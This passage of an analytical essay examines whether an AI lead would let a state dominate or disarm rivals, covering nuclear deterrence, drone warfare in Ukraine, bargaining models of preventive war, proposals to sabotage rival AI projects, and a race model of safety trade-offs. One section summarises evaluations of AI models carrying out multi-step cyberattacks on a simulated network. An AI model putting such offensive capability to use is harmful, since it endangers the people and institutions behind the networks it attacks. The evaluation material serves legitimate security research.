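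Weisiger's coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker can't see which road the reserve has taken, and better surveillance might reveal it. Air gaps can also be crossed. The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. But that attack hit one site and took years of preparation, so it doesn't contradict Weisiger's claim that there is no *reliable* way across.

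How much obedience matters depends on what the holder of the advantage wants. Building a friendly democracy in Afghanistan required the cooperation of millions of people. Forcing a government to dismantle its missiles or withdraw from a neighbour's territory requires much less cooperation.

### If the lead is wide

A defender of the second premise can reply that Weisiger assumes a narrow lead. Most of his evidence comes from wars in which both sides were competent and had similar technology, so each could counter the other's innovations. He accepts that the gap between armies that use AI effectively and those that don't would grow, and that the weaker armies should avoid conventional battle. If one country were ten years ahead, its rivals might not understand its weapons well enough to counter them. The leading country might also have so many machines that it could lose most of them and keep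 fighting.

This is a good reply to his points about tactics and resupply, but a weaker one to his point about nuclear weapons, which can protect a country that is behind in nearly everything else. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Even so, they have little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. A wide lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear-armed country only if it removed that protection.

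### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, see three ways to take it away. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

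Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite pictures of the water's surface to find a submarine, which underwater drones could then follow. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. The US Navy has had a temporary advantage before, though. Between the 1960s and 1980s it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

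Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and signals than its analysts can study. AI is good at finding patterns in such data, so it might greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Michael Horowitz, adds that drones could watch launchers continuously. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, decoy vehicles and faster trucks.

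Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to pass on the order to fire if its leaders were dead.

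The chance of disarming a rival therefore has to be extremely high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike on a nuclear rival worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

Here *π* is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is what the attacker loses by making the attempt. Suppose five submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Ignoring *I*, the strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 29 per cent of the damage from retaliation, which might include the loss of the attacker's largest cities. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all five, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent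 chance against each, and the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent of that damage.

This calculation treats the five submarines' chances as independent, which is a simplification, since one good decoy might protect them all and one breakthrough might expose them all. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike to check its estimate of *π*. As Lalwani put it, a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would still have to decide whether to believe it.

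An attacker might not insist on destroying a rival's entire arsenal, however. Some strategists hold that destroying 90 per cent of it would be worth a great deal, because losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Others reply that the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. Technology can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how much damage a government would accept.

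*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that a wide lead could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that finding submarines and intercepting missiles on a large scale has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, the leader could build dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could reach this position in two to five years, probably during the 2030s. He thinks the most technically feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most of a rival's missiles, trucks and bombers are at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. But he doesn't predict an attack. The leader could instead build up its forces openly, and a rival that saw no chance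 of surviving a nuclear war might give in without a fight.

The estimate depends heavily on costs. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but the article forecasts that AI could reduce military costs by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the attacker might need several interceptors for each missile.

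Even a tenfold reduction may be too optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show how much of their spending pays for mental work. Between 31 and 51 per cent goes on production, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. Any further savings would have to come from production, where some of the cost is physical labour and materials. Pimpale's example of where such savings might be found is a satellite's star tracker, which can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because manufacturers spread the cost of design and testing over few units.

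Present missile defences fall far short of what Winter-Levy describes. He puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile and the shots were independent, it would stop each missile about 96 per cent of the time, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven missiles. He notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

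The speed of a defender's response matters at least as much as its cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and plan to finish in 2031. A defender that responded to Pimpale's two-to-five-year breakout by designing a new submarine would be too late. It could much more quickly put up nets, build decoys and send more of its existing launchers on patrol. Those measures would help China and Russia more than Britain, which has all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

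The defender would also have to notice the danger. It could see new satellites and ocean sensors, but Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice a rival getting much better at analysing its existing data. Such a sudden improvement is the most plausible way for a country to gain the ability to disarm another before others could respond.

On the evidence available in 2026, a lead of months would probably not remove Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, let alone America's. North Korea's small arsenal is much more vulnerable. A lead of several years might be decisive even against a large nuclear power, but only if mass production also became much cheaper.

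AI can weaken deterrence well before it becomes decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the mere impression that an adversary can find a country's weapons may be enough to do this. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said he worries most about countries such as North Korea that doubt their own ability to retaliate. They might let local commanders decide when to launch, or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. A country might even start a preventive war rather than wait until it could no longer retaliate.

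### Drones in Ukraine as a test

Drones are the best available test of a forecast about automated weapons. In 2016, Horowitz and colleagues rejected claims that drones would soon remake warfare, and they expected air defences to stop drones from deciding most wars between states.

The most serious counterexample came in 2020, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in 44 days in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan's Turkish- and Israeli-made drones destroyed many of the Armenians' tanks, guns and air-defence systems. The Armenians had mostly old air defences and few ways to respond in such a short war, so this case fits the reply that a wide lead can achieve what a narrow one can't. Azerbaijan also needed infantry to capture the town of Shusha, and that capture decided the war.

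In Ukraine, the forecast at first seemed right for the reason Horowitz and his co-authors gave. Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence systems in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. By that summer Russia had organised its air defences better, and Ukraine was using the TB2 much less near the front.

Both armies then turned to small drones that were cheap enough to lose. Russia responded with radio jamming, which an earlier essay in Just Security called its most effective defence against Ukrainian drones. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. By February 2025, it estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment, although 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones failed to reach their targets.

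One countermeasure to jamming was to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, leaving no radio signal to jam. Russia used these drones on a large scale in its Kursk region from the second half of 2024, and Ukraine soon produced its own. The cable adds weight and can snag, and early models could fly only about ten kilometres. Soldiers responded to these drones by hanging nets over supply roads. In early 2025 Russian forces covered about two kilometres of road near Bakhmut.

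The other countermeasure was AI that guides the drone through the last part of its flight after it loses its signal. Using Steckler's figures for AI-assisted navigation, about 75 per cent of drones arrive with it and 15 per cent without it. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $300, the cost of each drone that reaches its target is

- without AI: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300
- with AI: $800 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,070

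AI therefore cuts the cost of getting a drone to its target by about two-thirds, not counting operators' time or the enemy's next countermeasure. That advantage is well worth having, but it did not let Ukraine expel the Russians. Russia made little progress with its own drones either. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, estimated that Russia gained about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, roughly 0.7 per cent of Ukraine.

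The 2016 forecast was therefore right that drones would not decide this kind of war, but wrong that they wouldn't remake warfare. Air defences defeated the large drones that the forecast was about. Small drones weren't decisive, mainly because both sides had them and adapted quickly, as Weisiger would expect. We can't tell from this war what would have happened if only one side had been able to make small drones.

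Small drones also reached part of Russia's nuclear arsenal. In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia by lorry to destroy strategic bombers at their bases. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine attacked even though Moscow had said conventional attacks on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. The operation shows that nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the forces that carry them, although bombers parked in the open are much easier to hit than submarines or buried missiles, and Russia kept its ability to retaliate.

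### How far a simulated network is from a defended state

AI has improved faster at hacking than at most other military tasks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in RAND's earlier work got no statistically significant benefit from AI and almost never completed the harder tasks. The paper's own research found that the agents available in April 2026 put such attacks within reach of people without special expertise.

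That April, AISI reported how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed when attacking a simulated company network that AISI had built. The attack took 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so this result is better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

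The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In a real network, a failed attempt may lead the defender to disconnect machines, change passwords and warn other organisations.

The larger difference is that an attacker can steal a company's secrets or demand a ransom by taking over that one company's network. To disarm a country, an attacker would have to disable many military and civilian networks at about the same time, including some that have no outside connection, and keep them disabled while people tried to restore them. A 2026 article in Just Security cites a more ambitious theft, in which Chinese intelligence stole the security-clearance files of millions of American government employees and contractors.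 The theft, discovered in 2015, was a serious strategic loss, but it did not prevent the United States from fighting.

Reliability matters more as the number of targets grows. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of a hundred independent networks would disable all of them only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker's odds would be better if the networks shared software and could fail together, and the attacker might not need to disable every one. But nuclear powers deliberately use different software and separate channels for their most important systems, and some of those systems are not digital at all.

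Defenders will have AI too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine existing arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggests that attackers could benefit if the best models remain expensive to run, because a defender may be unable to afford them for every system it protects, while an attacker can concentrate on one. A government can reduce that disadvantage by using its best models on the few networks whose loss would be decisive.

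Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine are the closest thing to a full test of whether such attacks can disable a society. Russia had capable hackers and every reason to use them, but, as Weisiger notes, it never disabled Ukrainian society as earlier writers had feared. Most of that evidence comes from before AI agents could carry out long attacks alone. If such agents remove the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, Russia's past failures will be a poorer guide to what a state can do. The attacker would still have to predict the effect on networks it had never tested and, if the target had nuclear weapons, prevent their use.

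## Why governments have reasons to use an advantage

The argument's third premise is that a government with an advantage would use it to gain or keep power. A government that could disable or disarm a rival might still decide not to. People who believe the premise often point to the character of rulers, arguing that those who most want power are the most likely to get it. Political scientists who study war give reasons that apply even to ordinary rulers. Two governments that want only safety may arm against each other because neither can be sure what the other wants, and a government that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can.

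Using an advantage doesn't have to mean attacking. A government that threatens a neighbour until it gives up territory has used its weapons too.

### Whether people who want power get it

People who want power are more likely than others to choose a political career, put up with its demands and cling to office. Even a modest advantage at each stage of that career compounds. Suppose that one person in ten has a strong desire for power, and that such people are twice as likely as others to get through each of four stages: standing for office, winning a seat, joining the cabinet and becoming leader. The ratio of these people to everyone else starts at 1 to 9 and doubles at each stage, reaching 16 to 9, so they make up 64 per cent of leaders. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, they would make up 19 per cent.

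Nobody has measured the real advantage, and the evidence for it is indirect. Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers found in 2017 that people who scored higher on narcissism were more interested in running for office, but most people who would consider running never do. In a 1987 study, the psychologist David Winter scored American presidents' inaugural addresses for language about power and found that presidents with higher scores were more likely to take the country into war. But speechwriters draft these addresses, and a president who already expects a conflict has reason to talk about strength.

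Institutions also affect who wants to work for the state. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that students in Bangalore who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found that more honest students were more drawn to public service. Both studies measured honesty in future civil servants rather than the desire for power in a head of government, but they suggest that government jobs can attract either more honest or less honest people.

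Selection for an appetite for power is probably harsher in dictatorships. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and about two-thirds of them fell in coups. Someone with little appetite for power probably wouldn't last long among colleagues who might stage a coup. But a dictator may also cling to office because he fears prison or death if he loses it, so his behaviour doesn't show how much he enjoyed power in the first place.

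Hereditary monarchs got their positions by birth, so they should have been unusually peaceful if selection were the main reason that governments use force. European history gives little sign that they were. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all had hereditary emperors when they went to war in 1914. Selection may well make some leaders more dangerous, but something else must also push governments towards war.

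### Arming out of fear

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem states face because no world government protects them from one another. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as a sign that it was right to worry.

This can happen even between governments that think well of each other. Suppose a government believes there is a 90 per cent chance that its neighbour is peaceful and a 10 per cent chance that it will attack if it sees weakness. An attack would cause a loss of 20, and enough weapons to prevent it would cost 1, in the same units. The expected loss from staying unarmed is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the weapons cost, so the government buys them. The neighbour now has a little more reason to be afraid, and makes the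 same calculation. If both are in fact peaceful, they have bought weapons that neither would have needed if it had known the other's intentions.

The dilemma depends on governments being unable to verify each other's intentions, and on weapons being useful for attack as well as defence. Robert Jervis, who developed the theory in the 1970s, argued that it becomes much milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with AI, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's software, and a satellite photograph of a datacentre does not show which the model is being used for.

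Speed creates a similar pressure. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours about a question from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. A commander might want to keep people in charge but feel unable to, because an enemy that didn't wait for human approval could fire first.

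Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but armies at war have no outside authority that can stop the fighting. He does not think the outcome is inevitable. American officers still see a lot of value in human judgement, and he thinks finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first. Work's question also assumes that speed would make up for bad decisions. It might for a system that shoots down missiles, but not for a decision about whether to start a war.

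The security dilemma better explains why governments acquire an advantage than why they use one. A government that wants only safety could keep its weapons in storage, but it has a reason to attack if attacking first makes victory much more likely. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) compares this situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most of all like to shoot the other in the back.

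Suppose two states are in dispute over a prize. Each has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if the other does, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A state that attacks first can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize, so each would need at least 60 per cent of it to be content with peace, and they can't both have that. If the chances were 55 and 45 per cent, each would need only 45 per cent and they could easily agree.

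Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such an advantage usually makes war more likely by leaving less room for a deal when something else has gone wrong. Faster weapons would probably have the same effect.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

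War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side has secrets about its strength or determination and an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that will be stronger later can't bind itself to keep it. This can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to keep it from becoming stronger.

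Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in every round, such as the revenue of a disputed province. Each values the next round at 0.9 times the present one, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One state is in decline. It has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but will have only a 0.2 chance from the next round on. The winner keeps the prize for ever, and war costs the declining state 1. Its expected payoffs from war are

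- fighting now: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- fighting later: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1

In the next round, the rising state will know that its rival can get only 1 by fighting, so it will offer only that much. To keep the peace until then, the most it can offer is the entire prize in the current round, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, which fights because it can get 4 by fighting now.

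A permanent equal split would give each state 5, whereas war now gives each of them 4 if it costs the rising state 1 as well. But the rising state would have reason to demand more once it was stronger, and nobody could make it keep the agreement. The declining state does better by waiting only if its later chance of winning stays above about 0.43, because 1 + 0.9 × (0.43 × 10 − 1) is about 4, which is what it gets from war now.

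In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it faces no threat of attack. His example is the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much more of the world's oil would have given it considerable leverage over a country that depended on imports.

The example assumes that the shift is sudden, certain and visible to both sides, and that the winner of a war takes everything permanently. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

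| Change to the example | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 1.9 | Fight |
| The rising state later keeps only as much as it could get by fighting | 4 | 3.7 | Fight |
| The chance of winning falls by 0.05 a round, over six rounds | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| There is only a one-in-five chance that the shift will happen | 4 | 4.06 | Wait |
| War costs 4.5 instead of 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
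| Victory lasts three rounds, after which the declining state is weak whoever won | 1.1 | 1.9 | Wait |

The pace of the decline makes a large difference. If it is spread over six rounds, the declining state ends up just as weak, but the rising state can concede enough in each round to keep it from fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalizes this result. Bargaining fails when one side's power grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. Powell found that the same condition also explains wars over first-strike advantages and over territory that would make its new owner stronger. The model gives little reason to expect war if AI capabilities improve steadily and rivals stay within months of each other. It predicts a greater risk if AI begins to speed up its own development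 and one country suddenly pulls far ahead.

Uncertainty about whether a shift in power is coming may not prevent a war. In the example, the declining state attacks if it thinks the chance of the shift is above about 22 per cent. A government that saw a one-in-four chance of a rival's breakthrough would attack, even though three times in four the breakthrough would not have happened. If it had no idea that a shift was coming, it would not attack. Secrecy can therefore protect a rising state, but a rival that suspects a secret project may attack even if there is no project.

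The best protection against preventive war is the destruction it would cause. Powell measures a war's destructiveness as the fraction of the prize it destroys. When states care a lot about the future, a war that destroys a fifth of the prize makes sense only if the chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the prize or more, no fall is large enough to justify it. A nuclear war would be much more destructive than that, so the threat of retaliation should discourage preventive war between nuclear powers as long as the threat remains credible.

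Powell also describes a motive for war that exists even if the balance of power never shifts. A state has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival. If this costs 0.2 per round in the example, the total is 2, which is twice the cost of the war. A government might then prefer to fight one war to end the threat. An expensive race to build datacentres could create a similar motive, although few governments would expect a war with a major power to be cheap or to end the threat for good.

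History gives the commitment problem limited support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them and Austria-Hungary. Once it was, a Russian promise to leave the Balkans alone would have been worthless. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that predicting any particular war is like predicting a coin toss.

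A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this as a way to remove their reason for attacking. The equivalent for AI would be sharing models or chips, or accepting arms control limits on them. It would be hard to persuade a public to accept this if it had been told its safety depended on staying ahead.

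### Sabotage as a cheaper kind of preventive war

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. A country that is falling behind might attack to stop the leader, and a leader that expects others to catch up might use its advantage before losing it.

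Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would turn to sabotage first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The possible actions they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each government would know that its rivals could wreck a project they found too threatening, so none would try to build an AI that put everyone else at its mercy.

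In the worked example, sabotage is a way to stop the shift without going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would be hard to prevent. A buried datacentre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't go ahead, so the precedent is better evidence that governments consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

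Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether the threat would work, because there is no clear point at which a rival should act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a government that ignores each step may find that it has waited too long. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing its own successors with no human researchers would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested them by taking down the American power grid.

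However, a rival may not see the line being crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal understates this difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could hide datacentres or spread the work among many sites, and that outsiders who knew a model existed might still be unable to tell how dangerous it was. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the decisive phase could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, but their claim depends on forecasts of a process that nobody has seen.

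Sabotage might also fail or achieve only a short delay, because engineers can rebuild a datacentre or restart training somewhere else. As the last row of the table shows, a victory that soon wears off may not be worth what it takes to win. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, identifies two assumptions behind such plans: that governments can detect dangerous progress, and that stopping it would prevent AI smarter than people.

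Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack. If the loss is the same either way, it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that rivals could respond to its defiance with something worse.

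That answer raises what seems to be the most serious objection, that an attack on a datacentre might start the war that sabotage was supposed to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney say that under the 2018 American nuclear posture review, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the risk of escalation is real, but say that it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

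The case that governments have a motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects is therefore much stronger than the case that the threat of sabotage would keep a stable peace. Intelligence agencies routinely do work like spying on a rival's AI companies and preparing to attack their networks. Whether a president would order the attack would depend on how confident officials were that the rival was about to pull ahead, that the attack would succeed, and that the rival would not hit back too hard. They would probably be unsure about all three.

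Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will make the standoff safer. Inspections could prevent a war over a project that doesn't exist, but better information doesn't solve a commitment problem. Powell uses Britain in 1939 as an example. British leaders had been unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they became more willing to fight as they realised that he would not be satisfied with anything they were prepared to give. An inspector's report that a rival really was about to build superintelligence might have the same effect.

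Other proposals try to make a rival's lead less frightening. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy calls for making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and for developing ways to counter an enemy's new weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and relies on restraint, reassurance and resilience. If such defences worked, a rival's breakthrough would have less effect on the chance of winning a war, so governments would have less reason to attack before it came.

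### Trading safety for speed

A race can also endanger people who have no part in it, because each competitor has a reason to skimp on safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

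A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and there are *n* teams, each chooses

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, these produce the following chances of disaster:

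| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The two enemies would both gain from an agreement to be careful. At a safety level of 0.5, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 per cent chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With full precautions, each would get 0.5. But each would be tempted to break the agreement and make a disaster more likely, even though neither wants one. If one team kept to full precautions, the other could lower its safety to 0.8, which would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54.

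This formalises the argument's claim that competitors will neglect everyone else's welfare, without requiring them to be callous. The model counts only the losses that a disaster causes the teams themselves, so they would take even fewer precautions than is good for them, and people outside the race have no say. The Pentagon makes the same kind of trade-off when it judges that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which corresponds to an *e* of at least 1.

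When neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, halving their enmity removes the danger entirely. Adding competitors usually increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than taking risks. Better information is often harmful, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to hurry. This complicates proposals for governments to inspect each other's AI projects. Inspectors would have to check precautions without revealing how far each project had got, or the governments would need an agreement strong enough to outweigh the temptation to hurry.

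The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values of *µ* or *e*. The model also assumes that the first team to succeed gets everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams choose once and can't later punish a team that cheats. In practice, some safety work improves the product, because an AI system that doesn't follow instructions is of little use to an army. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a race between countries and finds that adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Governments that took those dangers seriously would benefit from slowing down together.

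### Why the type of government matters less than it seems

The rulers in these models don't have to love power. Fearon's states want a larger share of something valuable, but they understand each other perfectly and would prefer to avoid war. The teams in the race model want to succeed without causing a disaster. An elected government in the same position would face the same temptations as a dictator, so the third premise applies to democracies too and doesn't depend on the weak evidence about who gets into office.

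Keeping advanced AI away from dictators would solve only part of the problem. A democracy that pulled far ahead would create the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war attractive to its rivals. Its good intentions would do little to reassure them, because it couldn't prove that those intentions would last past the next election. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

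A government can also exploit an advantage without fighting. If the declining state in the worked example waits, its position from the next round on is worth 1, equivalent to a tenth of the prize in every round. The rising state gets the other nine-tenths, though this is still a limited use of power. The models give no reason to expect unlimited conquest, and in them governments hold back under some conditions, such as high costs, slow shifts in power and gains that wouldn't last.

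The type of government can still affect those conditions. A personalist dictator may suffer fewer of the consequences of a war than a leader who has to face voters, which would make him more willing to start one. A democracy's promises may be somewhat more believable, because courts, legislators and journalists can make them harder to break in secret. Conquest by a dictator would also usually be worse for the conquered. These are reasons to worry more about dictators, but a democracy with the same lead might use it too.

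If the character of rulers matters most, we would expect elected governments with a large military lead to have held back much more often than autocracies did. We would expect little difference between the two when they faced similar threats and potential losses if rivalry and shifting power matter most.

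## What states did when they held a large military advantage

History offers a test of those two expectations, but the famous cases, such as Omdurman and Hiroshima, are a biased sample because people remember them for a government's use of its weapons. People rarely remember cases in which a government held back. In 1946, for example, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and wanted Canada's uranium, but it did not take over Canada.

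A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose twenty governments have had an overwhelming lead over a neighbour, and five of them (25 per cent) attacked. If historians write about all five attacks but only one of the fifteen cases of restraint, their readers will find five attacks in six cases, or 83 per cent.

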